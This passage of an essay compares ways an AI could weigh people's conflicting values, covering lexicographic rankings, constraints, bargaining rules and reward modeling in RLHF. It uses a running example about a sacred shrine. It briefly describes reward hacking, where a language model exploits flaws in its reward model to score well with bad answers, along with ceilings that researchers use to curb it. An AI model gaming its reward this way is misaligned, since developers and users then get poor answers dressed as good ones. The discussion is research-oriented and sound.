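Large weights can enforce a ranking if the top value can't change by less than some minimum amount. Suppose the AI could never alter the shrine's risk by less than one in a million. With M above a million, even Chloe's full comfort couldn't outweigh the smallest possible change. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weights of this kind for an AI that should accept human correction. The agent has five separate goals: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the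 truth, having little impact on its surroundings, and doing its task. The task comes last, and its reward has an upper limit. Without that limit, no finite weights could guarantee that the higher goals outweigh the task. Nayebi proves that the higher goals still dominate when the agent's estimates contain some error.

### When absolute values get too much power

Absolute values can also get far too much power, as they do in the case of Sophie, who is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that forbids lying. Her utilitarian scale spans twenty billion lives, so under range normalization a lie that saves x people is right only if

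0.99 × x/20,000,000,000 > 0.01

so x has to be more than about 200 million. A theory that Sophie thinks almost certainly false therefore settles nearly every choice in which a lie might help someone. With only 0.000001% confidence in it, she would still have to let 199 people die.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer scaling by variance, which shrinks the absolutist scale. Suppose half of Sophie's options involve a lie. She may then lie to save five relatives if the standard deviation of utilitarian value across her options is less than about 250 lives, as it surely is for most people. If only one option in a hundred involves a lie, the limit falls to about 50 lives. Scaling by variance thus gives more weight to a rule that few options would break. For Chloe, losing the shrine counts for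 2 points under this method if half of the AI's plans would destroy it, but 10 if only one in a hundred would. For Ben, going from 1,000 units to none counts for about 3.5 points if every division is equally likely.

Comparing theories without rescaling their values can be worse. Suppose someone is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining probability to the view that a lie is as bad as losing 10^100 lives. If both theories value a life equally, telling the lie is as bad in expectation as losing 10^94 lives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it perverse that such an improbable view should determine what the person does.

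Chloe's power over other people also depends on how long their scales are. If Ben's scale covers only the AI's 1,000 units, his loss of all 1,000 slightly outweighs the loss of the shrine. If progress extended his scale to ten billion units, almost ten million people like him would each have to lose 1,000 units to outweigh one shrine. The shrine would still count for as much on Chloe's scale as AI made more possible, because a standing shrine is already at the top of her scale and a ruined one at the bottom.

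### Limits, budgets and prices

A weighted sum can't simultaneously protect the shrine as strictly as Chloe would, count her comfort as fully as Ana's, and limit her total influence to 1 point. With M at 999, her comfort counts for less than Ana's. The other repairs give up something else.

| Repair | Weight of the shrine | Weight of her comfort | A 1% risk to the shrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large number, M = 999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | Costs 0.01 |
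| Constraint allowing no risk | Unlimited | 1 | Blocks the plan |
| Constraint allowing one in a million | None below the limit, unlimited above it | 1 | Blocks the plan |
| One budget, split evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | Costs 0.005 |
| A full budget for each tier | 1 | 1 | Costs 0.01 |
| Fixed price of 1,000 points | 1,000 | 1 | Costs 10 |

The AI could treat the shrine's safety as a constraint, maximizing the sum of ordinary scores but considering only plans that leave the shrine in no danger. Hardly any plan qualifies, because a delivery truck could skid into the gate, and the shrine could catch fire even if the AI does nothing. When every option carries some risk, the constraint rules out all of them.

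The designers could count only the risk that the AI adds, and treat doing nothing as adding none. The AI would then always have a permitted option, though doing nothing would often be the only one. Or they could rank the two goals as Chloe does, so that the AI first finds the plans with the lowest risk and then chooses the one with the highest total. This always produces an answer, but the AI would spend all 1,000 units on fire protection to cut the risk from two in ten million to one in ten million. Ana's and Ben's scores would matter only when the AI chooses between plans with exactly the same risk, and if it estimates risks finely, it will almost never find two such plans.

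Two absolute constraints can also conflict. Suppose Farid now holds a nearby spring sacred, and the only pipe that could save it would run under the shrine. No plan keeps both entirely safe. If the AI ranks one constraint first, it gives the person who holds it unlimited weight over the other person. If it treats them equally and adds up the risks, it will lay a pipe that cuts the spring's risk from 10% to 1% and raises the shrine's from zero to 5%. The shrine's safety can then be traded, but only for the spring's. Tetlock's hospital experiments suggest that people object less to a trade of this kind than to one for money.

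One person may also hold both places sacred and be unable to rank them, which breaks the axiom that people can compare any two gambles. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, show that such preferences can still be represented by several ordered lists. One option is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every list. This representation describes the dilemma accurately but doesn't determine where the AI should put the pipe.

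The AI could use a **probability threshold** and ignore risks to the shrine below one in a million. This would fit the judgments of the many people in Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment who called a harm unacceptable but approved a tiny chance of it. But if the threshold applies to each decision separately, the small risks add up. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a year, each with a risk just under one in a million, would more likely than not destroy the shrine within about 700 years.

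If the limit applies to all its decisions together, the AI can take a fixed total amount of risk and will take it where it gains most. Suppose the last project to fit within the limit adds 0.001 points for a one-in-ten-million risk. At that rate, the whole shrine is worth 10,000 points. The limit has made the shrine tradable for points again, at a rate that the designers never chose and that rises whenever better projects become available.

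A threshold can also lead an AI to choose at random between a plan it may follow and one it must reject. Suppose the limit is 1%. One plan gives Ben 100 units at no risk, and another gives him 500 at a 2% risk, so the AI has to reject the second plan. But if it tosses a coin between the two, the overall risk is 1%, which is within the limit, and Ben gets 300 units on average. The AI therefore prefers the coin toss to the safe plan. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomize like this, because constraints violate the independence axiom as well as continuity. A strict ranking violates only continuity, and always has a best policy that doesn't randomize.

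The designers could give each tier its own budget, scoring the shrine and Chloe's comfort separately and deciding how much each should count. Splitting her 1 point evenly between the two is the same as setting M to 1. She would then have real influence over everyday decisions, but the AI would accept a 40% risk to the shrine to heat her house, even though she would accept none.

They could instead give everyone 1 point for sacred values and 1 for everything else. Chloe's comfort then counts as much as anyone's, but her total influence is 2 points. Ana and Ben hold nothing sacred, so they either lose a point or move it to their ordinary interests. If they move it, Ana's flat counts for 2 points and Chloe's comfort no longer counts equally. If they lose it, Ben has a good reason to claim that he holds something sacred too.

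Finally, the AI could give the shrine **a large but finite weight**, counting it as 1,000 points and leaving Chloe's comfort at 1. Ana's and Ben's scales total 2 points, so the AI would never accept more than a 0.2% risk to the shrine for their sake. In a city where a million people would each gain 0.01, their combined 10,000 points would outweigh the shrine. This comes closest to how most people with protected values behave, since they refuse ordinary trades but not every conceivable one. It also gives Chloe about 500 times as much influence as Ana and Ben combined. Someone has to justify that number, and people can gain by passing off a strong preference as a sacred one.

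### Training an AI to put one goal first

Reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, usually uses a single numerical reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several goals only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those goals, a result they compare with Harsanyi's theorem. A strict ranking of goals is not a weighted sum except in trivial cases, such as when the goals always agree or always conflict. A single reward can still rank the right policy first, but it will put some of the others in the wrong order. This matters because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy.

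Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the agent a separate reward for each goal. In one of their methods, the agent estimates how much of each reward every available action will eventually bring. It discards all actions that fall short of the best one on the top goal by more than a small tolerance. It then does the same for the next goal with the actions that remain, and so on down the list. Suppose an AI looking after Chloe's affairs makes these estimates:

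| Action | Shrine | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the old boiler | 0.9990 | 0.2 |
| Fit a new boiler | 0.9985 | 0.9 |
| Run a gas main past the shrine | 0.9500 | 1.0 |

The AI ignores the gas main risk and fits the new boiler if its tolerance is 0.001, but it leaves the old one if its tolerance is 0.0001.

The agent needs some tolerance because its estimates are never exact, and without it the lower goals would almost never count. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds the right policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions, but nobody knows that difference in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the eventual loss on the top goal is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the agent's discount factor for future rewards. If γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.001, the loss could be as high as 0.1, which is as bad as a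 10% chance of losing the shrine at once. Because the tolerance is a threshold for each decision, the losses can add up over time.

Their other method trains the agent on the top goal first and then on the next goal, with a penalty if performance on the top goal falls below the level it had reached. The training software keeps raising the penalty while the shortfall lasts, so in effect it searches for a finite penalty large enough to protect the top goal.

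Skalse and colleagues tested both methods on tasks that ranked a safety goal above a performance goal. In one task, the agent had to cross a grid to a target without entering unsafe squares, but a tenth of the time it slipped at random and moved in the wrong direction. One of their agents was the safest of all those tested but never earned any reward. Under a strict ranking, that can be the right choice when every route to the target carries some risk. Two of their other agents were about as safe as most of the rival methods, which used fixed limits, and earned more reward.

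In another task, the agent had to drive through a busy intersection. None of the methods learned to crash noticeably less often than a car moving at random, but the agents still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. Chloe might not agree if an AI failed to learn how to protect the shrine and moved on to her heating. Their guarantees also cover only the policy that training produces, not what the agent does while it learns. *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward in offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded data without having to experiment.

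In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) study ranked goals in which every goal except the last has a threshold. Performance above the threshold counts the same as meeting it, so lower goals matter once the agent has reached it. They distinguish this from allowing some slack below the best possible result. "Arrive within 30 minutes" is a threshold, while "take at most 20% longer than the fastest route" allows slack. If a shrine already faces a five-in-a-million risk of fire, there may be no plan that keeps the risk to one in a million, but the AI can always choose a plan whose risk is within one in a million of the safest plan's.

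Tercan and Prabhu found that methods like the one in the boiler example often work badly with thresholds, and that the agent may never reach its destination. The right action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which these methods don't track. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the whole policy in small steps. Each step improves the most important goal that hasn't yet reached its threshold, in a direction chosen not to harm the goals above it. *LPPG-RL* (2025) uses a faster version of this idea and reports better and more stable results than Tercan and Prabhu's method or one of the 2022 methods.

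In all this work, the developer writes down the goals and their order. To apply these methods to the town, someone would have to rank the shrine above Ana's and Ben's interests. That would give the shrine the same unlimited weight that made the constraint so bad for them. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict rankings suit only goals that nobody should trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

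### Firm limits in published rules

The rules that AI companies publish for their models also contain limits that outrank other considerations. The main example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes publicly how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models are meant to respect "firm safety boundaries" and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI described an earlier version in similar terms, adding that developers and users could override most of its guidelines but not the rules that set the boundaries.

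OpenAI's Spec ranks instructions, whereas Chloe ranks outcomes. OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, because the company would then have to judge what is good for society on a broad range of questions. A model that follows the Spec therefore isn't maximizing a sum of everyone's scores, so nobody has to assign points to a shrine.

Limiting a model's conduct avoids some of the problems with limiting outcomes. A model can usually obey several prohibitions at once by declining to act, while no plan could keep both the shrine and the spring entirely safe. But declining to act doesn't stop someone else from knocking down the shrine, which is what Chloe wants to prevent.

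Small risks are as much a problem for these rules as for a constraint. Almost any answer has a tiny chance of helping someone do harm, so a model that treated every such chance as crossing a boundary could hardly answer anything. Someone has to decide how likely a harm must be before the boundary applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

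Under the Spec, the standing of Chloe's values also depends on who is using the model. If she asks it to help manage her house and tells it never to put the shrine at risk, her refusal to trade is an instruction the model should follow. If Ben asks for a plan to develop the plot, the model should weigh the circumstances of the people affected, but they don't set a firm limit. The shrine would have absolute protection from Ben's plan only if OpenAI had made it one of the boundaries.

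## Bargaining rules and the need for a best outcome

Range normalization fails if Ben's utility has no limit, and variance normalization can fail too if the spread of his utilities is infinite. Economists who study bargaining also have to combine utilities that have no common unit, and their best-known rule does not depend on how well off anyone could possibly be.

### Multiplying gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what two people should agree on if either of them can refuse. Each has a fallback, which is what they get without an agreement. The Nash solution is the option with the largest product of gains over the fallback:

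(Ana's utility − her fallback) × (Ben's utility − his fallback)

Options that leave someone below their fallback don't qualify. Measuring Ben's utilities in units a hundred times smaller makes every product a hundred times larger, so the option with the largest product stays the same.

Only this rule satisfies all four conditions listed in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025). First, changing the unit used to measure one person's utility doesn't affect which option the rule selects. Second, no available option is better for one person than the selected option and at least as good for the other. Third, people in identical positions do equally well. Fourth, removing an option that the rule didn't select doesn't change its selection.

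Suppose Ana and Ben get nothing unless they agree on how to divide the AI's 1,000 units. If Ana gets a units, the product is

(1 − e^(−a)) × (1000 − a)

which is largest when e^a = 1001 − a, so a ≈ 6.9. Ben gets about 993 units, almost exactly as he did under range normalization. The Nash solution treats small changes as if each person's weight were one divided by what they actually gain, while range normalization divides by the most they could gain. Here both people gain more than 99% of the most they could, so the weights nearly match.

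The Nash rule can also judge a yes-or-no project without an upper bound on anyone's utility. Suppose a project raises Ana's gain from 0.4 to 0.9 and lowers Ben's from 500 units to 400. The product rises from 0.4 × 500 = 200 to 0.9 × 400 = 360, so the project passes. Under range normalization, the verdict would depend on whether Ben's range was more than 200 units. The Nash rule compares proportional changes instead, and here Ana's gain more than doubles while Ben's falls by a fifth. The project would pass as long as Ben lost less than about 278 units.

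The two rules can also disagree sharply. Suppose Ben and his partner Dora both value every unit equally, and Dora receives one unit from elsewhere if Ben gets all 1,000. Maximizing the sum of their normalized scores gives Ben everything, for a total of 1.001, while the Nash rule gives each of them about 500 units. Steinerberger (2026) proves in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* that, for two people, cases like this produce the largest possible gap between the two rules.

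The Nash rule doesn't require each person to have a best outcome, but it does require a limit on what the AI can bring about. If the AI could always create more units, every option would have an alternative with a larger product. If it could give Ben a St Petersburg ticket, the product would be infinite as long as Ana gained anything, so the rule wouldn't determine whether she should get seven units or a hundredth of one.

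### Equal fractions of the best outcome

Nash's fourth condition drew an early objection from Luce and Raiffa. If the most that a person could get goes up, that person might reasonably expect more, even if nobody chooses the new option. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms. Under their solution, both people get the same fraction of the distance from their fallback to their best attainable outcome, and that fraction is as large as possible. For Ana and Ben,

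1 − e^(−a) = (1000 − a)/1000, so a ≈ 5.25

Both reach 99.5% of their best. If Ben's attainable gains had no limit, he would have no best outcome to take a fraction of, and the solution would be undefined. The solution therefore shares this difficulty with range normalization.

In the case where the two bargaining rules differ most, Steinerberger finds that the Nash solution gives one person their best outcome and the other person half of theirs, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person two thirds of their best outcome. Steinerberger also mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky result, so people may find that rule fairer even though it fails for Ben.

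Peitler and Schlag point out that neither rule can come from a shared ranking that obeys expected utility. If only one person can have a prize, both rules select a fair coin toss over giving the prize to either person outright, but under expected utility a coin toss can't be better than both of its results.

This causes the same problem as applying a curve to people's expectations. Suppose again that the AI can either give both partners 100 units or toss a coin and give one of them 300. Before the toss, the unequal plan scores 150 × 150 = 22,500 and the equal plan scores 100 × 100 = 10,000. After the toss, the unequal plan scores 0, because one partner gets nothing, and the equal plan still scores 10,000.

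### What the fallback decides

The Nash rule requires choosing a fallback but not a ceiling. The table shows how the division of the 1,000 units depends on the fallback.

| Without an agreement | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 6.9 | 993.1 |
| A fair coin decides who gets everything | 6.9 | 993.1 |
| Ben gets 900 units and Ana none | 4.6 | 995.4 |
| Ana gets 10 units and Ben none | 16.9 | 983.1 |
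| Each gets 500 units | 500 | 500 |

A coin toss for everything and an equal split both seem to treat Ana and Ben alike, yet choosing one over the other changes the division by 493 units. If each already has 500, Ana loses a little by giving any away, and Ben has nothing to offer in return. In the fourth row, Ana has almost no use for more than ten units, but the rule gives her nearly seven more because it compares her gain only with the tiny gain she could still make.

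The fallback can also reverse the decision about the project. If Ben would have 350 units without an agreement, the project lowers the product from 0.4 × 150 = 60 to 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the AI rejects it. Any fallback above 320 units has this effect. If the AI may leave the decision to chance, its best choice with a fallback of 350 units is to carry out the project with 35% probability.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as bargainers, each with influence in proportion to the person's confidence in it. Since theories don't actually negotiate, no fact settles what would happen if they failed to agree. One possible fallback is the worst available result for each theory, but this again requires a worst outcome to exist. This fallback also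 lets bad options affect the choice among good ones, as in their example of Abdullah, who awards grants and is torn between a view that counts all animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All animals | Only humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

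Suppose he is equally confident in both views. Without the rat experiments, the worst results are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with 5 × 9 = 45. If someone proposes the experiments, the first view's worst result drops to −50. Cash then wins by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585, although neither view favours the experiments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by looking for the worst result only on the Pareto frontier.

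A fallback based on what people already have would be less arbitrary but would carry existing inequalities into the bargain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that timing matters, because someone who wants a few things intensely and values everything else linearly may be easy to satisfy while they still lack those few things. Once they are rich, only the linear wants remain, and a bargain has to divide everything else.

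Ignoring units also has a drawback. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes two people who want the same item, which one values at $100 and the other at $50. A rule that ignores units must treat them as if both valued it at $50.

### Extreme stakes

Because the Nash rule does not depend on the units of utility, nobody gains influence by multiplying all their utilities by a billion. Kaczmarek and colleagues take this to show that their bargaining approach resists fanaticism, in which an unlikely view with enormous stakes dominates a decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the approach is more resistant than comparing stakes directly, but "not completely immune".

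Their example is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but knows that about 10^19 of them are alive at any time. If she multiplies her small doubt by the number of insects, she should devote almost all her time and money to helping them. Under the Nash rule, the answer depends on the fallback. Suppose she gives the insect view 1% and an ordinary view 99%, with these values:

| | Ordinary causes | Insects | Fallback |
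|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary view | 1 | 0 | −200 |
| Insect view | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To account for Heiyau's confidence in each view, the rule raises the view's gain to the power of the probability she gives it, then multiplies the results. The ordinary view gains almost as much from helping insects (200) as from ordinary causes (201), while the insect view gains 1 from helping insects and nothing from ordinary causes. The product is therefore largest when Heiyau devotes everything to insects. This happens whenever the ordinary view's fallback is below −99. If that fallback is 0, the rule gives helping insects only a 1% chance.

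Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't know whether real cases meet this condition, and they are not sure that fanaticism is always a mistake. They tentatively prefer a weighted sum with normalized values. When people bargain with each other, the same arithmetic weakens the position of anyone for whom failing to agree would be a disaster.

Unbounded stakes can distort the bargain even with a fallback of zero. Suppose the stranger promises Ben a trillion units, has a one-in-a-million chance of keeping the promise, and demands everything Ana has except a hundredth of a unit. Ana's gain falls from 0.999 to about 0.01, but Ben's expected gain rises from 993 units to about a million. The product of their gains is ten times larger, so the AI accepts. It would refuse only if the stranger also demanded nearly all of Ana's last hundredth of a unit, because the product falls to zero when she has nothing.

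Chloe's influence depends even more on the fallback. Strictly, the Nash rule doesn't apply to her, because it needs ordinary utilities, but we can use surreal numbers instead. If her fallback is a ruined shrine, a 1% risk to the shrine then lowers her gain by 1%, and her comfort only breaks ties. If her fallback is a safe shrine, any plan that adds even the slightest risk leaves her worse off than no agreement, so she can veto it, and the rule works like a constraint that allows no added risk to the shrine.

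Her priorities also make her easy to exploit. If Ben could credibly threaten the shrine, Chloe would give up all her comfort to slightly reduce the chance that he carried out the threat. Forethought warns about this kind of threat, in which someone threatens to create what another person hates unless that person gives in. An AI that used the threatened outcome as the fallback would reward people for making such threats.

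### Giving everyone a share

The AI could instead divide the resources and let people use their shares as they like. Ana and Ben would get 500 units each, and nobody would need to compare their utilities. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a similar division between moral theories. In their example, Jane is torn between paying for deworming pills abroad and supporting soup kitchens at home, so each theory controls a share of her money in proportion to her confidence in it. The theories can then trade, and the Nash rule sets the terms, with the original division as the fallback.

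A report for the Happier Lives Institute argues that starting from shares is better than applying the Nash rule directly, because the rule penalizes caution. In its example, a donor is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. If both theories are risk-neutral, the Nash rule gives global health 60% of the money under two of the usual fallbacks. If the first theory values money by its square root, global health gets only half. Ana is far more cautious than that theory, which helps explain why she gets seven units rather than 500.

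Equal shares can be wasteful, since Ana has almost no use for most of her 500 units. She could trade some of them if Ben has something she wants. On a larger scale, Forethought imagines people with modest ideals taking the Milky Way while total utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, so that both groups get nearly everything they want. Two groups that each want the whole universe to worship a different god have much less to trade.

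Separate spending can also cancel out. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, a fertility programme is worth 10 and a contraception programme −10 on one of Jane's theories, and these values are reversed on the other. If she divides her money equally between the theories, half goes to each programme, which achieves nothing by either theory's standards. Malaria nets are worth 3 on both theories, so a bargain between them puts all the money into nets.

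People who share a risk need the same kind of agreement. Suppose a flood has a 70% chance of destroying everything Ana and Ben own, and preventing it costs 600 units. Each has 500 units, so neither can pay for it alone. Under the Nash rule, Ana pays about 494 and Ben about 106, leaving her with 6 units and him with 394. Both prefer this to the risk, and Ana pays most of the cost because losing the units matters little to her.

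People's AI agents may fail to reach such agreements. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave groups of 4 to 16 simulated researchers a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everybody achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents for each researcher achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the results. The agents drew on a common budget instead of owning shares, so the experiment doesn't show whether dividing the budget would also have failed.

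### One shrine and many decisions

Dividing units can't settle what happens to the shrine. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest lottery tickets for choices that can't be split. Ana, Ben and Chloe would each have a one-in-three chance of deciding, so the shrine would have a two-thirds chance of being destroyed unless they agreed on something else. On the 0–1 scores from the original choice, the lottery is worth 0.67 to Ana, 0.67 to Ben and 0.33 to Chloe. A fair coin toss between Build and Mixed is worth 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 to them, in that order, so all three would prefer it.

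One of the three authors finds this sort of randomizing plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The alternative is to choose the option with the highest probability in the lottery after any agreements have been made. Without an agreement, that option is Build, and Chloe loses to the majority.

She might do better if the AI considered several decisions together, because she could give way on the others in return for the shrine. But then the result depends on how the AI groups its decisions, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In the earlier pair of choices, the AI gives either Ana a flat or Ben 1 unit, and then either Ana a small gift or Ben 999 units. With the worst result for each person as the fallback, an AI that applies the Nash rule to each choice separately tosses a fair coin both times, but one that applies it to both choices together gives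 Ana the flat and Ben the 999 units.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should include every plan the decision maker can settle on at the time. A person can't settle on a plan for a whole life at once. An AI might be able to settle thousands of decisions together, so an upgrade that let it plan further ahead could change who gets what, even if everyone's preferences and resources stayed the same.

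## How training AI on human preferences sets hidden ceilings

A bargaining rule requires someone to choose a fallback, just as range normalization requires someone to choose a range. Developers who train language models on human feedback make similar choices, but they usually treat them as technical settings and rarely discuss how much weight the settings give to different people.

### From choices to reward scores

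Most feedback takes the form of comparisons. A person sees two answers and picks the better one, and developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

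When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 4.6 gives it a 99% chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the scores have no upper or lower limit, and that developers fit them to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

These scores look like von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but they reflect how consistently a person chooses, not which gambles the person would accept. Suppose Ben picks the better of two answers 99% of the time. Dora cares just as much but is easily distracted, so she picks it only 73% of the time. The model scores the two answers 4.6 points apart for Ben and 1 point apart for Dora. If developers fitted separate scores for the two people and added them up, Ben's preference would count 4.6 times as much as Dora's.

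### When someone never picks the other option

If a person always picks A over B, a larger gap between their scores always fits the choices better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who has beaten another in all five of their games. An infinite gap would mean that the loser will never win, and five games are too few to conclude that.

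One remedy is to add imaginary results to the data. Add-one smoothing adds one choice of A and one of B, so ten choices of A out of ten become eleven against one. The gap is then ln 11, or about 2.4. For 1,000 choices out of 1,000, it is ln 1,001, or about 6.9. Analysts can also add fractions of a choice. Glickman suggests basing the amount on how likely a person who has chosen A once is to choose it again.

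| Added to each side | Chance of repeating a single choice | Gap after 10 out of 10 | Gap after 1,000 out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| 1/98 | 99% | 6.9 | 11.5 |

Analysts can instead try several amounts of smoothing and keep the one that best predicts choices they have set aside. This doesn't help with a person who always chooses A, because the choices set aside all favour A too, so the smallest amount tried predicts them best. Analysts can also penalize large scores (a form of regularization) or stop training early. In the simplest case, the gap between the two options' scores grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so training for twice as long adds about 0.7.

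All of these methods replace infinity with a number that depends on the developers' settings and the amount of data. Suppose Ana always picks a blue front door over a green one, though she would take the green one for a small discount. Chloe always picks saving the shrine over having a warm house. After ten choices each, add-one smoothing gives both of them a gap of 2.4 between their two options. If the developers asked Ana about doors 1,000 times instead, her gap would be 6.9, and her preference for the blue door would count almost three times as much as Chloe's preference for saving the shrine.

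*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing options whose scores are fairly close, because estimates become unstable when the gap is large. Developers could find a close comparison for Ana by offering the green door at larger and larger discounts until she hesitated, but no offer of comfort would come close enough in value to the shrine to make Chloe hesitate.

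Comparisons between guaranteed amounts can't distinguish Ana from Ben either. If both always prefer more units to fewer, they give identical answers, even though Ana's utility is nearly flat after ten units. Suppose developers ask each of them ten times about 0 units against 1, ten times about 1 against 2, and so on. With add-one smoothing, every step adds 2.4 to the estimated utility, so both get a straight line with no ceiling, which is right for Ben but wrong for Ana. If the questions go up in steps of five units instead, the estimated utility of ten units drops from 24 to 4.8 for both.

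### Unanimous choices in direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that this penalty has no effect on the final result when choices are unanimous. If people always choose A over B, the implied gap between them is infinite, and a fully trained model never produces B, however strong the penalty. In a small dataset, choices can be unanimous by chance. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour A about half the time.

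Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback suffers less from this problem because its reward models fit the data imperfectly, which keeps their scores finite and in effect sets an unintended ceiling. Gheshlaghi Azar and his co-authors consider this imperfect fit crucial for keeping the language model close to its original behaviour.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proposes replacing the unlimited score with an answer's chance of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1. Suppose a model starts out giving answers A and B equally often, and people always prefer A. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 1, the new method settles on giving A 62% of the time. With a strength of 0.1, it gives A 99.3% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) ends up at 100% in both cases.

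Their experiments used toy problems with three or four options, and later results make the warning look less urgent in practice. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found DPO simple and effective on dialogue data. Developers can also stop training before the gap grows very large. On the theoretical side, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that a version of the bounded method that collects new comparisons during training is equivalent to a form of Nash learning. Nash learning trains a model so that people prefer its answers to any rival model's at least half the time.

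### Ceilings against reward hacking

Developers also put explicit limits on reward scores, usually to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model learns to get high scores for bad answers by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Very high scores are often the least trustworthy, and a ceiling reduces the incentive to pursue them.

Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, to compare several ways of transforming the score. They measured how often another AI system preferred the model's answers after reinforcement learning to its answers before, adjusting for length. A result of 50% means no improvement.

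| Score used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% |
| Clipping | One standard deviation either side of the average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | A ceiling but no floor | 47.6% |
| Min–max | Lowest and highest scores so far become 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | A floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 | 70.8% |

Clipping caps the scores, but it failed here, perhaps because its limits moved with them. In a separate test, lowering a fixed ceiling did improve the answers. Min–max uses the range normalization formula with a reference range that widens whenever training produces a new extreme.

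The sigmoid method subtracts a reference answer's score from the new answer's score and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference. The result is the probability the reward model assigns to the new answer being better than the reference. With larger models, training on the raw score again led to collapse for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but not for Qwen3-4B. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to raise the best result reached during training. Its main benefit is that good results last longer, so the exact point at which developers stop training matters less.

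Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) introduced the log-sigmoid in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They object that Bradley–Terry scores treat every improvement as equally valuable, however good the answer already is. Taking the logarithm of the sigmoid makes each further improvement count for less, but lets losses grow without limit. The bounded view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find least implausible has a similar shape, with a ceiling on goods but no floor under bads.

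In these experiments, a single reward model covers everybody, so the curve transforms a pooled score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes other systems that estimate a separate reward function for each user. In those systems, the choice of curve would directly affect how much each person's preferences count.

Suppose a plan would please Ana and her sister Eva, giving each a gap of 2.4 over the present situation, but would destroy the shrine, giving Chloe a gap of −6.9.

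| Curve | Ana and Eva gain | Chloe loses | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.9 | Rejected |
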